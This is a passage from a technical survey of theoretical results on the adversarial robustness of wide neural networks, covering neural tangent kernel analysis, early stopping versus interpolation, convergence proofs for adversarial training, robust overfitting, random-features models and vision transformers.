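The theorem conflicts more directly with the assumption, in a 2019 convergence proof for adversarial training by Gao and colleagues, that a robust network exists near the random initial weights. Wang and colleagues argue that, apart from differences in activation and output weights, their result suggests that no such network exists. This applies only at perturbation radii of order 1/√d and above, because the theorem does not rule out robustness at smaller radii. The theorem also does not cover networks that learn features, because their weights move much further from initialisation.

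## Ordinary training in the infinite-width limit

Lazy training keeps the weights close to their random starting values, but they still move enough to fit the data. In the infinite-width limit, an explicit formula gives the function the network computes at every moment of training. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) uses this formula to determine when ordinary training, on unaltered inputs, produces a robust function. For smooth targets in a fixed input dimension d, the function is robust if training stops at the right time. If training continues until the network fits noisy labels exactly, the error under attack grows without limit as the number of examples n increases.

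### Early stopping as a filter

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In the lazy regime, with K the neural tangent kernel and the squared error averaged over n examples, it gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(x)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nK(x,x_i)\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

Let **K** be the n × n matrix of the values K(x_i, x_j), k(x) the list of the n values K(x, x_i), and y the list of labels. If the network's output is zero at the start, the solution is

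$$f_t(x)=k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-t\mathbf K/n}\big)\,y.$$

Hou and colleagues make the output start at zero by building the network from two halves with identical random weights and subtracting one half's output from the other's.

The exponential acts on each eigenvector of **K** separately. An eigenvector is a pattern of n numbers, one per training input, and its eigenvalue λ sets how fast the network learns that pattern. By time t, the network has fitted a share 1 − e^(−λt/n) of the part of the labels that follows the pattern. At t = 50, this share is 99.3 per cent if λ/n is 0.1, but only 0.5 per cent if λ/n is 0.0001. In the second case, it doesn't reach 99.3 per cent until t = 50,000.

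The network is slow to learn differences between the labels of nearby inputs. Suppose K is 1 between each input and itself and 0.99 between two different inputs. The pattern that gives both inputs the same label then has eigenvalue 1.99, and the pattern that gives them opposite labels has eigenvalue 0.01. The network therefore learns what the two labels have in common 199 times as fast as it learns their difference. For a smooth target, most of that difference is noise, so stopping training early lets the network learn the common part without fitting most of the noise. Hou and colleagues prove that, in general, the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix has the same order as the smallest distance between two training inputs.

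Real networks have finite width m, and the bound that Hou and colleagues use for the resulting error shrinks only as m^(−1/12)·√(ln m). Even at a width of a trillion, with all other factors set to 1, the bound is 0.53. It shows that the formula becomes exact in the limit, but not that it is accurate for any network in use.

### The best possible robustness on new data

Hou and colleagues study regression, in which the label is a real number. The inputs come from the unit cube [0, 1]^d, with a density bounded above and away from zero, and each label is y = f\*(x) plus independent noise. The adversarial risk of a trained function f at radius r is

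$$R_r(f)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|x'-X\|_2\le r}\big|f(x')-f^*(X)\big|^2\Big],$$

where X is a new input, x′ stays in the cube, and the average also covers the random training data. Unlike the size laws, it concerns errors on new data.

A small adversarial risk also limits how often an attack can change the sign of the score. Suppose the risk is 0.01. If |f\*(X)| is at least 0.5 and an attack flips the sign, the squared error is at least 0.25. This can therefore happen for at most 0.01/0.25, or 4 per cent, of inputs.

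How low the risk can go depends on the smoothness of f\*. Hou and colleagues measure it with a Sobolev norm, which combines the size of the function with the size of its derivatives up to order s. (The order need not be a whole number.) For targets whose norm is below a fixed limit, the smallest worst-case risk that any method can achieve is, up to a constant factor,

$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

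The second term is the usual error from learning from n noisy labels. The first is the error caused by the attack, and more data cannot remove it, because even the exact target f\* takes different values at X and X′. With d = 5, s = 3 and n = 10,000, the second term is about 0.0066. At r = 0.05 the first term is 0.0025, so, ignoring constants, the attack adds less error than the limited data does.

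Early-stopped networks reach this rate. Hou and colleagues first show that the functions with finite NTK norm on the cube are exactly those with finite Sobolev norm of order (d + 1)/2, however many hidden layers the network has. For a target with s > d/2, they then prove that the NTK predictor attains the optimal rate if training stops at

$$t^*=n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)},$$

and that a sufficiently wide network does the same. In the example above, t\* is about 152.

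The proof splits the error under attack into the ordinary error at X and the change in the trained function between X and x′. Existing results on kernel methods show that the ordinary error has the optimal rate at t\* and that the Sobolev norm of the trained function stays bounded. In two or more dimensions, a function with a bounded norm satisfies

$$\int_{[0,1]^d}\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le r}|f(x')-f(x)|^2\,dx\ \le\ C_6\,r^2\,\|f\|_{H^s}^2,$$

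where the number C₆ depends on s and d. The trained function therefore changes little within most small balls.

The stopping time does not depend on r, so the same training gives the best rates for both ordinary and robust error. But the stopping time depends on s, which a user rarely knows. Hou and colleagues offer a kernel method that adapts to an unknown s, but it is not gradient flow on a network, and its guarantee is worse by a factor of (ln n)⁵, about 66,000 for n = 10,000.

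### Training until the noise is fitted

If training never stops, the predictor converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, which is the function of smallest kernel norm that fits every label. Hou and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian noise and a bounded target, its adversarial risk is at least

$$D\,\log(n r^d)$$

for some constant D > 0, provided that n·r^d goes to infinity as n grows.

This happens because an attacker can move a new input onto a training input with an unusually noisy label. A ball of radius r contains on the order of n·r^d training inputs, and the interpolant passes through all their labels. If f\* is nearly constant across the ball, the highest and lowest labels typically differ by about 3σ with 10 training inputs and 6.5σ with 1,000, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. At least one of these two labels is half that range or more from the true value, so the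 expected squared error is at least about 2.4σ² with 10 inputs and 10.5σ² with 1,000.

This argument uses only the fact that the function fits the labels, so it applies to every interpolating function and is not specific to wide networks. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, had already calculated the adversarial risk of the best possible interpolating method for a slightly different smoothness class. When n·r^d is small, fitting all labels adds to the optimal risk a term of order n·r^d, roughly the chance that a noisy training input lies within distance r of the test input. Once n·r^d is of order 1, the risk no longer goes to zero. When n·r^d exceeds a multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(n·r^d). Because the target is bounded, always predicting 0 would eventually give a lower risk.

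For a fixed radius, more data can therefore make an interpolating method less robust, an effect that Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. They demonstrated it on functions of one variable. For one target and a radius of 0.1, the adversarial risk of an interpolating method with the optimal ordinary error rate rose from 1.233 to 2.246 as n rose from 80 to 300, while the risk of a local polynomial fit that does not interpolate fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

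The damage can occur before training reaches an exact fit. Hou and colleagues extend their lower bound to every time after n^(6/d + 1). For n = 10,000 and d = 5 this is about 630 million, whereas the recommended stopping time is 152, and neither theorem covers the times in between. Peng and Yang look instead at the size of the remaining errors, and show that fitting every label to within a constant multiple of √(log n) does not worsen the rate, but fitting to within a constant does. However, a function allowed the first tolerance can ignore nearly all of the noise, because the largest of 10,000 Gaussian noise terms is typically about 4σ.

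Low error on unperturbed inputs does not guarantee robustness to attack. Hou and colleagues consider a kernel designed by Haas and colleagues, which adds a very narrow spike to the NTK. Its interpolant is smooth almost everywhere and jumps to fit the noisy labels only in tiny neighbourhoods of the training inputs. Its ordinary error goes to zero for smooth targets, but its adversarial risk grows at least as fast as log(n·r^d), because the attacker can move inputs into the spikes.

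### How much data the lower bound needs

The condition on n·r^d is hard to meet even in a few dimensions. With r = 0.05 and d = 5, r^d is about 0.0000003, so log(n·r^d) is positive only for more than 3.2 million examples. The ball's volume is 5.26·r⁵, so if that many examples were spread uniformly, each ball would contain about five of them. With d = 10 and r = 0.1, the threshold is 10 billion examples.

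Below the threshold, interpolation need not add much error. For r = 0.05, d = 5 and n = 10,000, Peng and Yang's extra term n·r^d is about 0.003, less than the 0.0066 that any method incurs by learning from noisy labels. The best interpolating method is then about as robust as the best method of any kind, ignoring constants. The NTK's own interpolant may still be much worse than the best one. Hou and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, its error does not vanish even without an attack.

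Hou and colleagues computed the exact NTK predictor for a sine function of one variable, a sine function of five variables, and a medical data set on diabetes with ten variables. In every case the risk first fell and then rose as training continued, and they regard the rise as confirmation of the lower bound. For a repeat of these experiments, they report sample sizes from 50 to 400. With 400 uniformly spread inputs, a ball of radius r = 0.05 contains about 40 training inputs in one dimension but fewer than 0.001 on average in five. The theorem's mechanism can therefore explain the one-dimensional result, but in five dimensions almost no test input has a training input within distance r. Ordinary overfitting is the more likely cause there, since the risk also rose at r = 0.

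Hou and colleagues also trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on ten one-dimensional examples. When training stopped at the best time, the learned function followed the target smoothly, but after full training it had sharp peaks at the noisy labels. To remedy this, they tried averaging the predictor over randomly shifted inputs after discarding extreme values. This kept the risk stable in one dimension but worked poorly on the five-dimensional and medical data.

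Peng and Yang show the effect of dimension more directly with data on 392 cars. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict fuel consumption, and measured its error after 30 and 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. With two input variables, the ordinary error rose by 14 per cent between those points, while the error under attack at a radius of 0.1 in the maximum norm more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. With seven variables, the error under attack rose less relative to the ordinary error. If the 300 training inputs were spread uniformly, an attacker starting from a typical input could reach an average of about 12 of them in two dimensions and 0.004 in seven.

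In the two-variable case, the error under attack was lowest at epoch 20 and the ordinary error at epoch 30. This is consistent with the theorem that one stopping time works for both errors, because the theorem concerns rates and allows different constants. But in practice, stopping when the ordinary error is lowest may be too late for the best robustness.

### Clean labels

In a fixed dimension, the failure comes from fitting noise. Without noise, the lower bound disappears and exact fitting can be harmless. If the target f\* has a finite kernel norm, it fits every label, so the minimum-norm interpolant has a norm no larger than that of f\*. The inequality for early-stopped networks then implies that the interpolant changes little within most small balls. The interpolant equals f\* at every training input, and smoothness keeps the two close everywhere else once the inputs fill the cube densely.

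When the dimension grows with the data, even perfectly clean labels do not make interpolation safe. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, prove this for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, where n and d go to infinity at a fixed ratio. The label is θ\*·x for a vector θ\* of length 1, and the attacker may only move at right angles to θ\*, so the true answer never changes. Let a be the distance between the learned vector θ and θ\*, and b the length of the part of θ perpendicular to θ\*. The robust risk is then

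$$a^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;r\,a\,b+r^2b^2.$$

An attack can exploit only the perpendicular part of the error. For the minimum-norm interpolant with d > n, a² is 1 − n/d and b² is (n/d)(1 − n/d) in the limit. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the length of θ, so it no longer fits the training data exactly. As the penalty increases from zero, b falls faster than the error along θ\* rises. Without an attack, the two parts of the error count equally and the best penalty is zero, but under a strong enough attack a positive penalty is better.

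Evaluating their formulas shows that the gain can be small. With d = 2n and r = 0.4, the robust risk is 0.77 for the interpolant and 0.75 for the best ridge estimate. With d = 8n, the interpolant's risk is 1.09, worse than the risk of 1 from always predicting 0. The inputs have length about √d, so the radius r is 0.4 times the scale ‖x‖/√d at which random networks are vulnerable.

Donhauser and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers trained on attacked inputs. They show that robust overfitting, in which robustness on new data worsens late in training, can occur without noise. In simulations, early stopping helped these classifiers as much as a penalty did, but the researchers leave a proof to future work. Early stopping also helped shallow networks distinguish the digits 1 and 3 after all hard-to-fit images were removed. Oddly, flipping a moderate share of the training labels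 made the unpenalised linear classifier more robust, because it could no longer fit all the training data, though a well-chosen penalty still worked better.

### When the dimension grows with the data

With noisy labels, the infinite-width network becomes steep if d is at least of order n. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness in random features and neural tangent regimes*, measures a function's average slope by the root-mean-square length of its gradient over the unit sphere. The result covers functions of the form Σ c_i·K(x_i, x), which include the minimum-norm interpolant. If such a function fits the training data ε below the noise level, its average slope is at least of order ε√n, up to logarithms. The interpolant attains this bound for ReLU. The size law permits a constant slope here because the network has infinitely many parameters, but the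 kernel solution does not achieve it.

Narrow bumps around the training inputs can fit noisy data with a tiny average slope. Dohmatob's lower bound would fail if the kernel could produce such bumps, but a kernel of fixed shape cannot.

A rough calculation shows where √n comes from. For inputs on the unit sphere, the kernel has the form K(x, x′) = h(x·x′), so the gradient of the trained function at a new input x is

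$$\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,h'(x_i\cdot x)\,x_i.$$

In high dimension, x is nearly perpendicular to every x_i, so each h′(x_i·x) is close to h′(0). For noisy labels, the coefficients c_i are of order 1, and for n below d, the x_i are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the sum has length about |h′(0)|·√n. Up to a constant, this is the slope of a linear fit to random labels. With n = 3,000, √n is about 55, so a score of 1 guarantees a radius of only 0.018 on inputs of length 1.

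The slope h′(0) is positive for the NTK of ReLU networks but zero if the activation is even, meaning it gives the same output for t and −t. In the even case, the terms h′(x_i·x) are of order 1/√d and the gradient has length about √(n/d), which is at most about 1 when n is below d.

This fits with the 2023 results of Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, because the NTK models they found to be robust at the size required by the law have even activations. ReLU, the activation in most of the theorems so far, is not even, so their positive result does not cover it. Dohmatob's lower bounds for finite networks whose width m is comparable to d are also smaller for the NTK, at √(n/m), than for random-feature models, at √n.

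Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in Deep Learning*, prove that width improves robustness in over-parameterised networks. They also prove that, in lazy training, depth helps under LeCun initialisation but hurts under He initialisation, which draws larger starting weights. However, they measure the average response to a random perturbation. An attack can produce a response larger by a factor of about √d, where d is the input dimension, so a network that is robust by their measure can still be easy to attack.

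### Why the guarantee and the fragility are compatible

Early-stopped NTK networks reach the best possible robust rate, yet Wang and colleagues prove that lazy networks are vulnerable at a distance of order 1/√d for inputs of length 1. The two theorems take different limits. Hou and colleagues hold d fixed while n grows, so 1/√d is a constant, and their guarantee is meaningful only for radii well below it. For a typical input on the unit cube, the corresponding scale ‖x‖/√d is about 0.58. At r = 0.58, the r² term in the bound is 0.33 before it is multiplied by its unknown constant, and a bound of that size does not rule out many successful attacks.

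The guarantee also requires more smoothness as d increases. The condition s > d/2 means the target for a 784-pixel image must have more than 392 derivatives of limited size. Under this condition the rate looks almost independent of dimension (with s = (d + 1)/2 and 60,000 examples, the term n^(−2s/(2s+d)) is about 0.004 for d = 784), but the constants in front of both terms depend on d and on the limit on the target's norm. Even sin(2πx₁), which depends on a single pixel, has a Sobolev norm above 10^313 when s is 393, because each derivative multiplies its amplitude by 2π. In the proof, the square of such a norm multiplies r², so the guarantee gives no usable number for images.

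The networks also differ at the start of training. The vulnerability theorem assumes independent random weights, which make the network's initial function steep, and lazy training cannot remove that slope. Hou and colleagues use mirrored halves that cancel the initial function and its slope, so their network does not satisfy the assumption. Its steepness must come from the data, as in Dohmatob's setting, where fitting noisy labels produces a slope of order √n. Hou and colleagues leave open what early stopping achieves when d and n grow together.

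## Adversarial training of very wide networks

The networks in the previous section never see an altered input during training. Adversarial training instead looks for weights W with a low worst-case loss on the training examples,

$$L_*(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le r}\mathrm{loss}\big(f(W,x'),\,y_i\big).$$

In practice, gradient descent lowers the loss on the inputs A(W, x_i) that an attack algorithm A finds within the allowed radius,

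$$L_A(W)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{loss}\big(f(W,A(W,x_i)),\,y_i\big),$$

which is never larger than L_*(W).

The usual convergence proofs for wide networks follow the outputs at n fixed training inputs. They show that the gradient stays large as long as the loss is large, so every step shrinks the loss. This argument fails when the inputs depend on the weights. A tiny change in W can make the attack jump from one side of the ball to the other, so L_A need not be continuous in W. The proof also has to control the network at every input the attack might choose, not just at n inputs.

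Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) avoided both problems in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* by treating the attack as an opponent in a repeated game.

### The attack as an opponent

Online learning is the theory of such games. In each round the learner chooses weights W_t, and the opponent, who may know W_t, then chooses a loss function. If all these functions are convex, gradient descent keeps the learner's average loss close to that of the best fixed weights in hindsight. The excess is called regret. In adversarial training, the loss function of round t is the average loss on the inputs that A has just produced. These inputs can depend on the weights in any way, because the loss function treats them as fixed once they are chosen.

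The losses of a neural network are not convex in the weights, but near the random start of a wide network they almost are. The argument is simplest for two layers, a smooth activation, inputs of length 1, fixed output weights ±1 and the factor 1/√m. The gradient of f with respect to the weights then changes by at most order ‖W′ − W‖/√m between W and W′, at every input on the sphere. A convex loss with bounded slope therefore satisfies

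$$\mathrm{loss}(W')\ \ge\ \mathrm{loss}(W)+\langle\nabla\mathrm{loss}(W),\,W'-W\rangle-\frac{C}{\sqrt m}\|W'-W\|^2,$$

which is the definition of convexity apart from the last term.

Let W_* have the lowest worst-case loss among all weights within distance R of the start. For a gradient step of size η taken within a few multiples of R from the start, near-convexity gives

$$\|W_{t+1}-W_*\|^2\le\|W_t-W_*\|^2-2\eta\big[L_A(W_t)-L_*(W_*)\big]+C\Big(\frac{\eta R^2}{\sqrt m}+\eta^2\Big),$$

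with a new constant C. The attack chose its inputs to harm W_t, so they cost W_* no more than its own worst-case loss L_*(W_*). Whenever the current loss is well above L_*(W_*), the step therefore brings the weights closer to W_*. They start at most R away and the distance cannot become negative, so this can happen only so often. Summing over T steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\big[L_A(W_t)-L_*(W_*)\big]\ \le\ \frac{R^2}{2\eta T}+\frac C2\Big(\frac{R^2}{\sqrt m}+\eta\Big).$$

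Taking η of order τ, T of order R²/τ² and m of order R⁴/τ² is enough to bring the right-hand side below a target τ. With R = 10, τ = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, that means 10,000 steps and a million units. The weights do not need to be explicitly constrained during training. If they move further than 3R from their starting point, they are at least 2R from W_*, which is further than when they began. By the inequality above, this can happen only if the loss at some earlier step was already within τ of L_*(W_*).

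The theorem for deep ReLU networks requires a much wider network, because the slope of a ReLU unit jumps when the unit switches on or off. Gao and colleagues show that a small change to the input has the same effect on the later layers as a small change to the first trained weight matrix. Known bounds for one input therefore extend to a small ball around it, and finitely many such balls cover the sphere. For H trained layers, the width must be at least order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ and at least order d². Training takes about R²H²/τ² steps, each followed by projecting the weights back into the allowed region. With R = 1, τ = 0.1 and constants of 1, the first width bound is 10 million units for one trained layer and about 650 billion units per layer for two. The guarantee applies to the best step of the run, which need not be the last.

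### A robust network near the start

So far the proof only compares the trained network with W_*, which could perform badly. For two-layer networks, Gao and colleagues show that W_* performs well if the function space of the NTK contains a function that stays close to the right label throughout the allowed region around every training input. They write this function as an average over random weight vectors. The network's initial weights are a random sample of these vectors, and if each unit's weights move by a distance of order 1/√m, the sum over units approximates the average with an error that shrinks like √(d/m) at all inputs on the sphere.

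Wang and colleagues disputed this claim, but their theorem on lazy networks assumes independent random weights. The two-layer network here, like that of Hou and colleagues, starts with paired units whose outputs cancel. Its initial weights are therefore not independent, and the theorem does not contradict the existence result.

The distance R depends on the data, and it can be enormous. For the activation ReLU(t)², Gao and colleagues obtain a width of order

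$$\Big(\frac1\tau\Big)^{d+1}$$

up to a logarithm and a constant that depends on the data and the allowed perturbations. The known approximation results bound the average squared error over the sphere, whereas an attacker looks for the single worst point. A function of bounded slope that is wrong by τ at one point is wrong by at least τ/2 in a ball with a radius proportional to τ. That ball covers a share of the sphere of order τ^(d−1), so it adds only about τ² · τ^(d−1) = τ^(d+1) to the average. The average error has to be smaller than this to rule out such a point. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and τ = 0.1, the width is 10^3073. The paper itself describes these approximation results as qualitative guidance only.

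A lower bound in the same paper is easier to take seriously. Suppose a class of classifiers can robustly fit any labels on any n inputs that are more than 2r apart. Place n/2 clusters far from each other, each made of d points very close together, with each point shifted slightly from the cluster's centre along a different axis. For any labelling of a cluster, a hyperplane separates the positive points from the negative ones, and the points on each side fit in a ball of radius r that stays on that side. A classifier that is right throughout both balls is right at all d points. The n/2 clusters give n balls, so the class can produce every labelling of the nd/2 points. Its VC dimension is therefore at least nd/2, which is 76.8 million for CIFAR-10. Fitting the labels without robustness is possible with a VC dimension of order n·log n.

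For networks of fixed depth, this implies on the order of nd parameters up to a logarithmic factor, as in the universal law, but without assuming noisy labels or isoperimetry. However, it requires the architecture to be able to fit every labelling of every well-separated arrangement of points, so one particular data set may need far fewer parameters.

### Polynomial width for well-separated data

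Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, kept the online-learning argument and replaced the existence proof. Their network has two layers and ordinary ReLU units, and no projection step. Let s be the smallest distance between any two training inputs, all of length 1. They assume that

$$\gamma=s(s-2r)$$

is positive, so r must be less than s/2.

The reason for this formula is a simple calculation with inner products. An altered copy of x_i has an inner product of at least 1 − r²/2 with x_i and at most 1 − (s − r)²/2 with every other training input. These two numbers differ by exactly γ/2. If q is a function that rises from 0 to 1 inside that gap, then

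$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x)$$

gives the right label on every altered training input. Zhang and colleagues take q to be a polynomial, and show that a degree of

$$D=\frac{24}{\gamma}\ln\frac{48n}{\tau}$$

is enough for an error of at most τ/3. A polynomial of this kind is easy for a network near its random start to imitate, provided that its coefficients are not too large. The proof bounds them by a multiple of 2^(6D)/γ. Because D is only logarithmic in n/τ, this exponential is a power of 48n/τ, with an exponent of about 100/γ. The required width is polynomial in d and in (n/τ)^(1/γ), so the dimension no longer appears in an exponent.

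The proof also has to show that the network is close to its linearisation at all inputs at once. A grid fine enough for this has about exp(d·log m) points. With the failure probabilities in earlier proofs, a union bound over so many points would need an exponentially large width. Zhang and colleagues show that the approximation fails at a given point with probability at most exp(−Ω(m^(1/3))), so it is enough for m^(1/3) to exceed d·log m by a constant factor. For CIFAR-10, with that factor set to 1, this step alone requires about 10^15 units.

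The existence step requires a far wider network. In the proof's setting, random inputs in high dimension are about 1.22 apart, and r is assumed to be at most about 0.05 in practice, so γ is 1.38. For n = 50,000 and τ = 0.1, the degree D is 296 and the bound on the coefficients is about 10^535. The network differs from its linearisation by an amount of order R²/m^(1/6), where R measures how far the weights have to move. The width m must therefore be at least of order (R²/τ)⁶. If R is as large as the bound on the coefficients, this minimum width has more than 6,000 digits.

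That is more than the 10^3073 from the older, exponential bound at the same τ, with the unknown constants set to 1 in both. The newer bound is an improvement in how the width grows with input dimension. At τ = 0.1, each extra dimension multiplies the older bound by ten but hardly changes the newer one if γ stays the same.

The newer bound grows quickly as training inputs get closer together. If the smallest distance is 0.5 instead of 1.22, γ falls to 0.2 and the bound on the coefficients rises from 10^535 to roughly 10^3700. Two similar images count as close even if they have the same label. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of 500 CIFAR-10 images to its nearest neighbour and found that only a small fraction had a very close neighbour. One could leave those images out and count them as errors. Even without an attack (r = 0), γ is s² and the width is still exponential in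 1/γ, although known bounds for ordinary training are polynomial in 1/γ. Zhang and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

### What a small training loss guarantees

Suppose the labels are ±1 and the loss is |f(x) − y|. A wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so an average loss of τ under attack means the attack succeeds on at most a fraction τ of the training examples. With τ = 0.1, up to 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images may still be vulnerable. Guaranteeing that none are vulnerable requires τ below 1/50,000, and every width above grows with 1/τ.

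The attack in this statement is A, the one used in training. If A returned every input unchanged, the theorem would be about ordinary training. Gao and colleagues list protection against other attacks as an open question.

Even the strongest version of the result covers only the training examples, which can mean little for new data. The function f\*, for example, is within τ/3 of zero at any input further than s − r from all training inputs, so its output is essentially uninformative for most new images. The trained network may well classify better than f\*, but the proof gives no reason to expect it. Gao and colleagues note that in practice, extra capacity lowers the robust training loss but has much less effect on robustness on new data.

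### Why the benefit fades

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described robust overfitting, in which adversarially trained networks become less robust on new data late in training. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) derives a formula for adversarial training in the NTK limit and uses it to offer an explanation.

They replace the limit on the size of the perturbation with a limit on effort. The attack follows the gradient of the loss uphill for a fixed time S, at a speed η_i(t) that may differ between examples. For squared error in the linearised network, this multiplies the error on example i by exp(g_i·η_i(t)·S), where g_i is the squared length of the initial network's gradient with respect to the input at x_i. Training then reacts to the enlarged errors. Averaged over random starts, the learned function is

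$$f_t(x)=k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\mathbf K\,\Xi(t)}\big)\,y,$$

where Ξ(t) is a diagonal matrix with the entries

$$\xi_i(t)=\int_0^t e^{\,g_i\,\eta_i(u)\,S}\,du.$$

The formula for ordinary training is the same except that every ξ_i equals t (for a loss summed over the examples). Adversarial training thus gives each example its own effective training time. If two examples are unrelated, so that **K** is the identity matrix, and an attack triples the error on one and doubles it on the other, then at t = 1 the network has fitted 95 per cent of the first label and 86 per cent of the second. In ordinary training it has fitted 63 per cent of both by then. At t = 10 it has fitted more than 99.99 per cent of both labels in either kind of training.

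If the perturbations are small enough, all the effective training times go to infinity as t does, and the exponential term vanishes. The network then converges to the minimum-norm interpolant, the same function that ordinary training reaches. Any robustness that came from differences between the effective training times is lost in this limit, but stopping early preserves it.

This explanation depends heavily on the limit. The linearised model evaluates the kernel at the unaltered inputs, so the attack changes how much each example counts but not the points at which the network learns. Such a model could hardly converge to anything but the ordinary interpolant. The simplification is reasonable in this setting because the input dimension goes to infinity along with the widths, which makes a perturbation of fixed length negligible relative to an input of length about √d. The approximation theorem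 also covers a fixed training period, whereas robustness is lost completely only after infinite time. In finite-width networks, the kernel changes during adversarial training, as Loo and colleagues found in 2022.

Fu and Wang use the formula to design a remedy, Adv-NTK. They treat the ξ_i as adjustable numbers, one per training example and class, and choose them to minimise the loss under attack on a separate validation set. For their experiments they used 12,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 10,000 to define the predictor and 2,000 for validation. The table gives robust accuracy on the test images, in per cent, for a maximum-norm radius of 8/255.

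| Network | Finite width, adversarial training | Infinite width, ordinary training | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.9 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.1 | 4.7 | 21.9 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.6 | 1.3 | 26.8 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.0 | 3.5 | 13.1 |

Adv-NTK clearly improves on the infinite-width network without it. Its lead over the deep finite networks means less, because they scored 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The table also gives the finite networks' results only at the end of training. When Fu and Wang tracked five-layer networks during training, the best robust accuracy exceeded that of Adv-NTK, which they attribute to nonlinear effects that the theory leaves out. Their comparison does not include an ordinary infinite-width network stopped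 at the best time, so it is unclear how much the separate clocks improve on a single well-chosen stopping time.

### When more units raise the robust error

Fu and Wang's formula covers only infinite width, so it does not show whether a narrower network would do better. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, answer that question exactly for a random-features model, in which training adjusts only the N output weights. The inputs x are standard Gaussian vectors, and the labels are β·x plus noise of variance σ², where β has length 1. The width N, the number of training examples n and the input dimension d go to infinity in fixed proportions. The output weights minimise the worst-case squared error on the training set under Euclidean perturbations of length up to r. The inputs have length about √d, so r is again in units of ‖x‖/√d.

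Their first step is to solve the inner maximum. An attack of length r switches few of the units that matter, so the worst error on one example is, in the limit,

$$|y-f(x)|+r\,\|\nabla f(x)\|.$$

The length of the gradient is nearly the same at almost all training inputs, so adversarial training adds a common penalty, proportional to that length, to every error. The nonlinear part of the random features can be shown to act like independent Gaussian noise, which reduces the problem to a min-max problem in five variables that a computer can solve quickly. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched the predicted curves closely.

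With n/d = 3 and almost no attack, the error shows double descent. It peaks at N = n, then falls again and is lowest with infinitely many units. Under attacks with r up to 0.5 and no label noise, the robust error is lowest at a finite N somewhat above n and then rises. At r = 1 and above, the error rises from the start, peaks at an N above n, and then declines, but never returns to its initial value of 1 + σ², which is the error of always predicting zero. With 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, even a weak attack (r = 0.1) can make the error rise over the whole plotted range in some settings.

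The comparison with the zero prediction looks worse for adversarial training than it is. In this data model the attacker may move x along β, which changes the true answer β·x while the label stays fixed. Without noise, even the true function has a robust error of r². Among its multiples c·β·x, the error is

$$(1-c)^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,r\,c(1-c)+r^2c^2,$$

and for r above √(π/2), or about 1.25, the best choice is c = 0. At r = 2, no one could beat the zero prediction with any positive multiple of the truth. At r = 1, however, c = ½ gives an error of 0.90, so a trained model that stays above 1 really has failed to find something better.

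The rise at smaller r is more informative, because a useful predictor exists there and adding units still makes the trained one worse. Hassani and Javanmard point out that laws of robustness give the network size needed to fit the data smoothly, but do not establish whether fitting the data is desirable under adversarial attack. The first layer of their model is fixed, so a network that learns its features could follow a different curve.

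### A strong signal in a vision transformer

In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, training more of the model's weights and using much easier data. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention, a set of learned weights, to determine how much each patch contributes to the answer. Their network is a simplified transformer with one attention layer and a fixed output vector. In their data, one patch contains a fixed signal vector, μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the label, and the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long. All other patches contain Gaussian noise perpendicular to both signals, with standard deviation σ_p in each direction. The attacker can change every patch by up to r.

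They prove that adversarial training drives the robust training loss close to zero and that the robust error on new data is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-r)^2}{\sigma_p^2}\Big).$$

The paper writes the exponent in terms of a signal-to-noise ratio, ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d), where d is the dimension of a patch. The attacker in effect shortens the signal by r, and the network does well if the remaining signal is long compared with the noise in a single direction. The network then fits its training data almost perfectly and still works on new data, which is called benign overfitting.

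How the network learns depends on r. If r is below about ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the width of the attention layer, training proceeds much as it would without an attack, and the attention learns to favour the signal patch. For larger r, up to a constant times ‖μ‖, the attack cancels the differences that attention would learn from. All patches keep nearly equal weight, so the transformer degenerates into a linear model. The linear model is still robust, but it learns more slowly and needs a stronger signal or more data. If r is larger still, the error on new data becomes significant.

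The theorem's conditions make its setting very different from that of Hassani and Javanmard. It requires d_h to be at least of order N²/τ² and d to be at least of order N²·d_h/τ², where N is now the number of training images, and both grow further if the signal-to-noise ratio is far from 1. If we ignore constants and logarithms, 100 images with τ = 0.1 and a ratio of 1 require d_h to be a million and each patch to have 10^12 dimensions. The signal is then a million times as long as the noise in any one direction. In the random-features model, by contrast, the part of x along β that determines the label is typically no larger than the part along any other direction, so an attack of length 1 can offset it. The transformer model's labels also have no noise, because the signal patch determines them completely.

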